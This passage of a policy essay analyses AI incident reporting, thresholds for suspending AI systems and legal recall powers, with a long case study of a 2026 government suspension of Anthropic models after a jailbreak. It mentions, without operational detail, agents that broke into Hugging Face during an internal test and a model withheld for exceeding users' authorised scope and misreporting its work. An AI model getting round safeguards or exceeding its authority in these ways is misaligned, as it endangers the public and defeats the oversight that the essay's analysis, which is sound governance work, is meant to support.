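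A central reporting system could help identify faults that no company can detect from its own incidents. If forty pharmacy chains used the same model and each reported one poisoning, the system's staff could spot the shared fault. Public incident databases cannot do this because they depend on the news.

The usual objection is cost. Gailmard and colleagues reply that a government can start small, expand over time and share the work with partners, without creating a new agency. Stein and colleagues suggest starting with staff who already track AI risks and having them collect public reports. Receiving reports is cheap, but they will mostly pile up unless the government also pays people to read them. If 100,000 reports arrive each year and each takes 20 minutes to read, that is about 33,000 hours, or 20 full-time staff, before anyone has investigated a single case. A large country can afford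 this, and the expense is small compared with what AI companies spend.

Companies also worry that a report will be used against them in court. FDA rules let a manufacturer report an injury without admitting that its device caused it. An AI law could go further and keep the report out of lawsuits, as with the NTSB's reports, while still letting victims demand the original conversations and internal emails. Reporting an injury on time should not excuse a company from paying for it.

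Trivial reports are a more serious problem. The FDA receives more than two million reports on medical devices a year, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could generate many more complaints. Requiring reports only above a high threshold of harm reduces the number but also excludes near misses. Another approach is to let companies summarise familiar problems instead of reporting each one.

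For years the FDA let some device makers file summaries of certain known problems in a database that the public could not search. In 2019 Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into it since 2016, including many with surgical staplers, and that doctors who checked the public database did not know about them. The FDA ended the programme and published the data. Summaries are a sensible way to handle large numbers of reports, but they need to appear in the same public database as other reports, with the number of incidents each one covers.

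Publishing details of a failure can also help attackers. If a report explains how a user got a model to give instructions for a weapon, others can try the same method on other models. The software industry has long handled security flaws by telling the maker first and publishing after the repair. A central office could immediately share the method with developers whose models might have the same weakness and publish the type of harm and the number of cases. It could release the details later or never. This works less well for open-weight models, because people who downloaded the faulty version may keep using it for years.

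### What the FDA's reports on AI devices show

The FDA's system is the best available evidence of what central reporting would do for AI, because it has for years covered medical devices that use machine learning. *More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) examines 266 reports about such devices from 2015 to October 2021. A patient was harmed in 16% of them, someone intervened in time to prevent harm in 4%, and a hazard could have caused harm in 66%.

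The most common contributor, in 82% of the reports, was a problem with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Tests of the algorithm on clean data would not have found these problems. Most reports concerned the device itself, but the 7% that concerned how people used it were about four times as likely to involve harm. A regulator that looked only at the most frequent type of report would have missed this higher rate of harm.

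These useful lessons came from only 266 reports, which is good evidence that a reporting system can be worth having without millions of cases. But the reports cover only problems that people noticed, linked to the device and chose to report. Staff will notice if a scanner's screen goes blank and blame the scanner, but if its software overlooks a small tumour, the doctor may find the tumour a year later and have no reason to suspect the software. Problems with use may be rare in the reports partly because hospital staff have little incentive to tell a manufacturer about their own mistakes.

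Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports on a much larger group of AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023. They concluded that the existing system is not good enough for judging whether the devices are safe and effective. Its categories suit a broken part better than a model that has become less accurate because the patients have changed, and many reports lack basic information.

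The FDA's device reports also lack figures on how often people use each device, and the FDA warns against calculating rates of harm from the reports. A new reporting system for AI could avoid this gap. Its form could ask for the model version, the date of the event and what the user did with the output, and each company could send a monthly count of uses for every version. Software companies already record most of this, whereas a thermometer maker can't know how often people use its product.

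## When the evidence justifies withdrawing a system

People may get hurt while a company waits for proof that its system is harmful, but withdrawing the system on a mistaken suspicion needlessly takes away something useful. Which mistake is worse depends largely on what people would use instead.

### Comparing a system with what would replace it

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has spread across the country and now has a million conversations about doses a week. At the old rate of 2 poisonings per 100,000 conversations, that leads to 20 poisonings a week. After an update, an alarm suggests that the rate has doubled, which would mean 40. Without the chatbot, parents would read the label, ring a pharmacist or guess, and there would be 25:

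| | If the signal is false | If the signal is real |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot stays on | 20 poisonings a week | 40 |
| Pharmacy suspends it | 25 | 25 |

Let *p* be the probability that the signal is real, *L* the weekly excess harm if it is, and *B* the weekly net benefit that users lose during a suspension, in the same unit. Here *L* is 40 − 20 = 20 and *B* is 25 − 20 = 5. Each week of suspension prevents *pL* poisonings on average and adds *B*, so the pharmacy should suspend the chatbot while it investigates if

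*p* > *B*/*L*

With these numbers the threshold is 25%. If *p* is 40%, we would expect 28 poisonings a week with the chatbot left on, so suspending it prevents three a week on average, even though the signal is more likely to be false than real. Requiring 95% certainty would make sense only if *L* were about 5.3 instead of 20, barely larger than *B*.

The pharmacy cannot determine *p* from the alarm alone because, as with automated flags, *p* also depends on how common harmful updates are. If its test catches 80% of harmful updates and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones, *p* is 64% when one update in ten is harmful but 14% when one in a hundred is. The pharmacy should suspend the system in the first case but not in the second.

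*B* can be large when the alternatives are bad. If most parents would instead use a general chatbot that led to 45 poisonings per million conversations, *B* would be 25, and suspending the pharmacy's chatbot would do more harm than good even if the fault were certain. The pharmacy would still have to repair the fault, but with the chatbot running. Sales are a poor guide to *B*, because a popular chatbot may be no safer than the leaflet in the medicine box.

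A suspension can also do one-off harm, for example if some parents never come back to a tool that would have protected them. If that harm equals 10 poisonings and the investigation takes two weeks, the suspension leads to 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 poisonings and prevents 40 if the signal is real, so the threshold rises to 50%. A suspended chatbot also produces no new outcomes, so investigators have only old records and tests. They should therefore decide beforehand which results would be enough to bring it back.

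### Disputed estimates and narrower restrictions

People who disagree about *L* and *B* may still agree on whether to withdraw a system. Suppose a patients' group puts *L* at 30 and *B* at 3, while the pharmacy puts them at 10 and 8. Their thresholds for withdrawal are then 10% and 80%. Both should keep the system if *p* is 5% and withdraw it if *p* is 90%. Their dispute matters only if *p* is between 10% and 80%, and then it is worth first finding out which estimate is wrong.

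If nobody can find out the value of *L*, the rule can use its average. When *L* is equally likely to be 10 or 30, the expected harm is the same as if it were 20. But averaging the guesses of two interested parties rewards whoever exaggerates more, so someone without a stake in the result should make the estimates. The pharmacy also holds most of the data. If it refuses to share the data, the decision-maker can reasonably assume that they would not have helped the pharmacy's case.

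Restricting part of a system is often better than switching it all off. Suppose the pharmacy could block only questions about babies, which would prevent 16 of the 20 excess poisonings and do harm equivalent to 2 poisonings instead of 5. Blocking them is worthwhile if *p* is above 2/16, or 12.5%. Going on to a full suspension would prevent 4 more poisonings but add harm equivalent to 3, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 75%. Between those two values, the pharmacy should block the questions about babies and leave the rest of the chatbot on. It is therefore reasonable to impose a narrow restriction earlier, and on weaker evidence, than a full suspension.

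### Irreversible harm

The rule treats a week of lost benefits as comparable to a week of harm. This is fair for a baby who recovers after two days in hospital. A death needs a much larger weight in *L*, but the rest of the calculation is the same.

The test is much less useful for disasters. Suppose a signal, if real, means a 1% chance each week of a disaster as bad as a million poisonings. Then *L* is 10,000 a week and, with *B* still at 5, the threshold is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 when the event has never happened. Almost any suspicion about a powerful model would pass the test, including one that a rival invented.

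Monitoring does little to narrow this down. A system with a 1% weekly chance of causing a disaster has a 59% chance of getting through a year without one. By the rule of three, a clean year excludes only weekly risks above about 6%. The main objection to relying on monitoring after release is that it lets some harm happen and learns from it to prevent more, which is too late if the first harm is the catastrophe.

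Some harm also continues after a suspension. A criminal who has used a model to find a flaw in a bank's software can still exploit that flaw after the model is switched off. A delay of a few days in suspending a system can therefore matter even if nothing visible happens during it. The decision then has to rest on evidence of what the system could do, which is easier to dispute than a count of injuries.

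### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government faced this kind of decision in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners to use in defending software. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with hacking.

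Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it on Thursday 11 June, according to Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

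On Friday, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models down. At 5:21 pm the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government permission before letting any foreign national use either model. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living there, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. By about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

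Most of the public technical detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. Officials explained their side mainly in anonymous interviews, and their strongest reason was the power of the underlying model. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* reports Senator Mark Warner's claim that the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) told him Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. No agency had confirmed this. If it is true, officials had good reason to worry about even a small gap in Fable's safeguards.

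A White House official told Politico that the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings and believed there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability (Hindustan Times, *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*).

By then, officials had already lost confidence in the company. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* describes how Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, then disclosed that roughly 50 more already had it. Officials said Anthropic took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Someone close to Anthropic replied that the company had quickly cut off that firm and had not withheld its name. This history gave officials a reason to discount Anthropic's assurances, but because it concerned who had access to Mythos, it is weak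 evidence about how well Fable's safeguards worked.

Accounts of that Friday conflict. A senior official said the administration had begged Anthropic for hours and used export controls as a last resort. Another complained that the government had asked for technical staff on Friday morning and they did not arrive until Sunday night. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports the same criticism in harsher terms. People on Anthropic's side said that the company was told in a 1 pm call to remove the models within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat, and that its staff met officials online all weekend. Both sides agree that officials wanted the models offline and that Anthropic thought the finding too minor to justify removing them.

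### What the jailbreak made possible

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several security flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, called the flaws minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published after further tests, reported that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

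Several outside experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with what the report contained and that defenders need this kind of help from AI. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, compared the ban to a death penalty for a speeding ticket. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes a more worrying result in Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, which records that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

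Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the flaws listed in Amazon's report, because officials could check it by giving the same tasks to the same models. It is weaker evidence about what a more determined user could do with the jailbreak. If Amazon's researchers stopped after finding a few easy flaws, weaker models could match every example in the report while Fable 5 could still find flaws that no other model could. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such ability. Someone independent needed to try the technique on harder tasks. If anyone did so before the shutdown, the results are not public.

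### The return and its price

Talks in Washington ended on 16 June with the controls still in place. Officials wanted Anthropic to account for everyone who had received Mythos and to strengthen Fable's protections. On 26 June they allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

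Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This conclusion is odd because the same department had ordered the suspension, though strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

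The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic published no figure for this. If the service handled 50 million coding requests a week and the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.2% of them, it would interrupt 100,000 more harmless requests every week. The disruption from the suspension ended on 1 July, but the disruption from wrongly blocked requests will continue for as long as the classifier runs and could eventually be greater in total.

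Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to a letter from Lutnick that Ghaffary and Eastland quote in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The company offered officials earlier access for testing and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. The effects reached OpenAI too, which the White House asked to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners at first, Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default.

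### Applying the rule to Fable

For Fable 5, *B* is what users lost by falling back on the next-best model. For some, the loss was small. Michael Semick, a Seattle entrepreneur who was building software with Fable, told the reporters that losing it would slow his business but not stop it. But Anthropic put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions, and small losses to that many people add up to a large total.

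*L* should likewise count only the damage that attackers could do with a jailbroken Fable 5 beyond what they could do with other tools. If other models could do everything the jailbreak unlocked, then *L* was close to zero and no value of *p* could justify a suspension. If the jailbreak gave attackers access to Mythos's full abilities, *L* was very large. The dispute therefore came down to whether attackers could get anything from a jailbroken Fable 5 that they could not get elsewhere, and experiments could answer that question.

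On the Friday evening, officials had a report from a credible company, a worrying opinion from the NSA and a model that might be able to break into almost anything. Suspending it for a few days while somebody ran the experiments seems defensible. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the export lawyer's case for stopping the export first and judging the technical merits afterwards. That case gets weaker each day, because comparing models on a handful of tasks takes days at most. On the public evidence, it does not justify a 19-day suspension. Officials may have known more than they published, but outsiders cannot credit them for evidence they kept secret.

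The order was also poorly matched to the danger. A jailbreak is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it, yet if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, American criminals would have kept their access while a hospital in London lost it. A restriction on the model's security abilities, or on customers whose identity Anthropic had not verified, would have been closer to the concern. Lawyers disagreed about whether export law could support the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority plausible but the facts unclear, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

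Anthropic's argument also has a weakness, because comparing each model with the others can justify keeping all of them available. If five companies sell models that can all help with the same attack, suspending one prevents nothing, since attackers will use the other four, but restricting all five might prevent a great deal of harm. The comparison is right for a company, which can only withdraw its own model, but a government can restrict the whole group and should calculate *L* and *B* for the group as well.

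### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble was that neither side had an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
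| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | Anyone can find it online |

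Adding the scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Reviewers may raise the result, for example if a fix will take a long time, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

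Adding up the scores is a questionable way to measure risk. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else gets the same total as one that scores 1 on each criterion. The first might give a single skilled team a weapon that nobody else has, while the second might be a nuisance. Reviewers can raise the level to catch cases like this, but then the result depends on their judgement again.

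The scale could not have settled the dispute over Fable 5 by itself. Anthropic would have given the jailbreak zero for capability gain, which makes it level 0 whatever the other scores are. An official who believed that it exposed Mythos-level abilities would have given it a 3 or a 4. They would still have disagreed about whether it exposed those abilities. But with a shared scale, both sides would have known which experiment to run first. On that Friday they were arguing about whether the finding was a "real" jailbreak, whether it was universal and whether Anthropic was taking it seriously.

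Who does the scoring matters more than the exact criteria. CNAS proposes different criteria: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it also works in long agent tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can reproduce it. It would also have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, and run it against models from across the industry. Trying variants would address the possibility that Amazon's researchers had stopped at the easy flaws. An assessment by people who had neither built the model nor ordered its suspension would have been even more convincing.

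Neither scale measures *B*, the other half of the decision. CNAS suggests matching the response to the severity level, from repairing the single fault, to making broader changes to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access. That is a sensible default, but a level 3 jailbreak in a model that hospitals depend on may call for a different response from one in a model that everybody could quickly replace.

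### Who should have to prove what

Anthropic argued in June that a narrow finding with no harmful result should not lead to a recall. This is close to a general position that a system should be withdrawn only when somebody has demonstrated excess harm. Commercial interest is not the only reason to hold this position. The people a system helps usually go uncounted, since nobody files a report when a correct answer keeps a baby out of hospital. Suspicions are very easy to raise, and a competitor can raise them. A court can review a measured rate of injury much more easily than an official's fear. Every current model is open to some jailbreak, so suspending models for having one would take all of them off the market.

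Requiring demonstrated harm before withdrawing a system is a serious problem when the harm is slow and diffuse. If a companion chatbot with 100 million users raises the share who become dependent on it from 2% to 2.5% over a year, half a million more people become dependent. A randomized comparison would need about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which a large company could easily arrange. But the result would take a year, and the requirement gives the company a reason not to run the comparison, in which case the harm would never be demonstrated.

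The opposite position is to act on credible evidence of a dangerous capability before it has hurt anyone. For catastrophes, this is the only approach that can work in time. Nobody would want to wait for a successful attack on a power grid to confirm that a model could help with one, and losing Fable 5 for three weeks does little harm by comparison. Testers can also gather this evidence early, by measuring what a model can do before criminals have used it.

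But this position offers little protection against the companion chatbot, which has no dangerous capability for testers to find. Each of its conversations may be pleasant and harmless. If officials stretched "dangerous capability" to include being enjoyable to talk to, they could suspend any popular chatbot. Even for catastrophes, the small thresholds calculated earlier mean that a determined official could justify suspending almost any powerful model. Officials who act early therefore need a check from outside the calculation, such as a requirement that someone else reproduce the evidence.

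Setting the thresholds and the procedure in advance provides some of that discipline. People can estimate *L* and *B* before they know whose product is at stake, which makes favouritism harder, and a company that knows what will count as evidence can start collecting it. Decisions are also faster because the process already exists. CNAS argues for this approach, and Anthropic's statement in June likewise called for a transparent process, set out in law, for the government to block unsafe releases.

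For the companion chatbot, a procedure could require the company to keep a random group of users on a version without the suspect feature, measure dependency in both groups after six and twelve months, and remove the feature if the gap exceeded a set size. This would still be slow, but it would produce an answer by a known date. For possible catastrophes, a procedure could let the government suspend a system for, say, five days on limited but credible evidence. The suspension would then end unless an independent laboratory had reproduced the danger, but it would be extended if the developer withheld access.

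Rules written in advance fail when events don't fit their wording, as happened with California's reporting law and the attack on Hugging Face. Companies can also learn to stay just below a threshold. A procedure therefore needs a way to deal with dangers nobody listed, and someone will have to use judgement in those cases, as officials did in June. Even so, fixed procedures look like the best of the three approaches, mainly because they can require proof of harm when there is time to get it and allow action based on capability when there isn't.

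The burden of proof is easier to assign before release. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. TheWrap reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell slightly short of the company's standards for staying within the scope of what users had authorised and for reporting on its own work. Inadequate results in OpenAI's own tests were reason enough to withhold the model, without evidence that anyone had been hurt. No customer had built a business on it, so *B* was only the value of having it sooner, and even a moderate suspicion was enough to outweigh that. However, the decision protects only the people who would have used the released product. Models can also do harm before release, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did during an internal test.

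## Who can order a withdrawal and how it is carried out

Most withdrawals need no legal power. The pharmacy can switch off its own chatbot, and the company that supplies the model can cut off the pharmacy if their contract allows it. An authority that wants to stop a system against its owner's wishes needs a law to do so, and each law requires a different finding:

| Who can act | On what finding | Use on AI so far |
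|---|---|---|
| Provider, under Article 20 of the EU AI Act | It has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act | None; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| National authority, under Article 79 | A system that poses a risk breaks the Act | In force since August 2026; no known removal |
| European Commission, under Article 93 | Removing a general-purpose model is "necessary and appropriate" | In force since August 2026; no known removal |
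| FDA, for medical devices | A reasonable probability of serious injury or death | Makers have recalled AI devices themselves |
| Federal road safety regulator (NHTSA) | A safety defect | Companies have recalled automated cars themselves |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | An unreasonable risk to the public, or misleading safety information | Cruise (2023), Waymo (2026) |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An unfair or deceptive practice | Several orders, including Rite Aid (2023) |

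American export controls, which took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, are missing from the table because nobody designed them for this purpose.

### The European powers

The AI Act uses "withdrawal" to mean stopping the further supply of a system, and "recall" to mean getting it back from customers who already have it or disabling it for them. The provider of a hosted chatbot can do both by shutting down the service. But if hospitals run the software on their own machines, a withdrawal leaves every installed copy working, and a recall is needed to remove or disable those copies.

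Under Article 20, the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the organisations that use it. Those organisations must also stop using a system if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Both duties take effect at the same time as the other postponed high-risk rules.

If the provider does not act, a national authority can. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 79* page, the authority evaluates the system and, if it finds a breach, requires the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the provider fails to do so, the authority must restrict or remove the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. The article is already in force, but the requirements for high-risk systems are not, so for now authorities can use it mainly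 against systems that break the Act's bans or transparency rules.

A measured rise in injuries can occur without any breach. The ambulance service's call-ranking system could have all its tests and paperwork in order and still send ambulances too late. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, an authority can demand corrective measures for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. This may be the more useful article for anyone who monitors outcomes.

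According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission "may request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Although this is worded as a request, a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, even though that is a more drastic measure.

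Italy's data protection regulator is the European authority that has taken chatbots offline, and it used older privacy law to do so. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. The regulator acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Its grounds were privacy and the protection of children, so it did not need to count injuries.

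### Recalls of cars and medical devices

A software recall rarely takes the product out of use. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they might drive at speed into roadworks on freeways. The cars kept working on city streets while Waymo sent them new software. ABC11's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) originally reported that Waymo was pulling almost 4,000 cars off the road, and had to be corrected.

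The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives the sequence:

- On 11 and 19 April there were six events in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures.
- On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either not recognised the roadworks or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
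- On 8 June Waymo's safety board decided on a recall.
- On 16 June Waymo began to install new software, which every driverless car had by 29 June. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

The company stopped the dangerous activity about three weeks before it decided on a recall. Stopping it protected people in the meantime, and the recall put the fault and the repair on the public record.

The repair did not fix the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to drive around police cars that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in other states too and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according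 to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. This time it had no repair ready. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, citing the filing, lists eight incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November.

None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, so the DMV acted on near misses. That seems right, because a car driving at freeway speed among construction workers could kill several people, and the DMV would have learned little more about the fault by waiting for an injury.

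Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. Its cars would stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then set off again before the lights had gone out (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the known violations came after the repair (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, though that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

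The DMV will lift the freeway ban once Waymo shows that its corrections work, but it has not published a threshold for showing this. Counting the closures that Waymo's cars pass would be a better measure than counting miles, because most miles of freeway have no roadworks. By the rule of three, 3,000 closures without an incursion would be good evidence that fewer than one closure in 1,000 leads to one. The closures would also have to be different ones. If seven cars with the same software all make the same mistake in one evening, or all pass the same cones correctly, that is closer to one result than to seven.

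A medical device recall can be a correction or a removal. Makers carry out nearly all recalls voluntarily, and the FDA grades each by danger, from Class I (a reasonable chance of serious injury or death) to Class III (harm is unlikely). In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and makers whose devices had no reported clinical validation had more recalls.

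About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is a reason to watch new devices closely. That figure probably overstates how early faults appear, because many of the devices were only a year or two old at the time of the count and could still be recalled later. The count is also a poor measure of how often AI devices fail, because makers recall them only for faults that somebody has noticed.

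### Permits: Cruise

A company is much easier to stop if it needs a permit. California's rules let the DMV suspend a permit immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety, and it suspended Cruise's in October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in a crash.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds, which amount to saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the order for the testing permit (California DMV, 2023), Cruise showed officials a video on 3 October that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. They learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. The DMV suspended Cruise on 24 October.

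The DMV reasoned that, because the car had pulled over with a person underneath it, Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. It made no claim about their crash rate, for which one crash is very weak evidence. The car was running under Cruise's deployment permit, but the DMV thought its behaviour raised the same concern about the driverless cars Cruise was testing. The missing footage also strengthened the case. The DMV depended on Cruise for nearly everything it knew about the cars, so it had less reason to trust Cruise's other assurances once the company had left out the worst part of one crash.

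The suspension had no set length. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but asking would not pause the order, and it could get its driverless permits back only after showing that it had corrected the deficiencies. An open-ended suspension like this can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Cruise never regained the permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

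Waymo's freeway ban is much narrower. It leaves the company's main service running on surface streets, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that losing freeways could change routes, journey times and fares. The difference is easy to justify because Waymo's failures happened in one setting and nobody alleged that the company had hidden them.

### Orders to stop using or delete a model

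The FTC has no law specific to AI, but it can act against unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. This test resembles the rule for suspending the pharmacy's chatbot, which also compares harm with benefit, except that the FTC must make a legal case before it can stop a practice.

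Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of its stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC said in a December 2023 complaint that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in areas where most residents were Black or Asian, and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and had no procedure for tracking how often it was wrong.

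Over five days, the system raised more than 900 alerts for a single person in over 130 stores, from New York to Los Angeles. No shoplifter could visit that many stores in five days, so the company could have learned that most of these alerts were false just by counting alerts per person, without checking a single face.

The order barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also required the company to delete the photographs and any models or algorithms built from them, and to tell others who had received them to do the same. Rite Aid would have to test and monitor any similar system it used later, and stop using it if it could not control the risks. The company had already switched the system off in 2020, after the news agency Reuters investigated it, so the order did not end the harm. It kept the system from coming back and warned other shops.

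The FTC had ordered deletions before. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. The FTC can also undo its orders. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, as part of the government's policy of removing obstacles to AI.

### The steps of a withdrawal

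Engineers have to carry out the decision, whoever makes it, and this goes badly if they have never done it before. The pharmacy has five options, from the mildest to the most drastic.

The pharmacy can **restrict** the chatbot by blocking questions about babies and leaving the rest on. This requires a filter that recognises such questions. If a third of the chatbot's million weekly conversations concern babies and the filter catches 95% of them, nearly 17,000 a week still get through. Some parents will also learn that the word "baby" leads to a refusal and ask about "someone who weighs 8 kg" instead.

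Restrictions work better when the boundary is easy to detect. A robotaxi's map shows whether it is on a freeway, for example. When Waymo found in May 2026 that its cars might drive onto flooded roads, it narrowed the conditions in which they operated as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Under California rules from April 2026, emergency officials can send a fleet an electronic order to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

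An operator can withdraw a harmful version by returning to an earlier one, but the earlier version must still exist, run on today's servers and give good answers to today's questions. Suppose a manufacturer doubled the strength of its paracetamol syrup in May, and a pharmacy updated its chatbot to match. If the pharmacy returns to the April version in June, every dose of the syrup that the chatbot gives in millilitres will be twice the correct one. The pharmacy should therefore test the old version on recent questions before switching, and preferably every week, so that the check is already done when an alarm comes. Other services may also depend on the new version. For example, a hospital that has connected its discharge forms to the chatbot may be unable to read the old version's answer format.

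**Suspend.** The pharmacy can switch the chatbot off in seconds, but parents will still need to know what dose to give. If a tenth of the million weekly conversations become five-minute telephone calls, the pharmacy will need more than 200 extra full-time pharmacists, whom it will not find in a day. A table of doses by weight, shown on the screen in place of the chatbot, would answer many of the questions and costs almost nothing to prepare.

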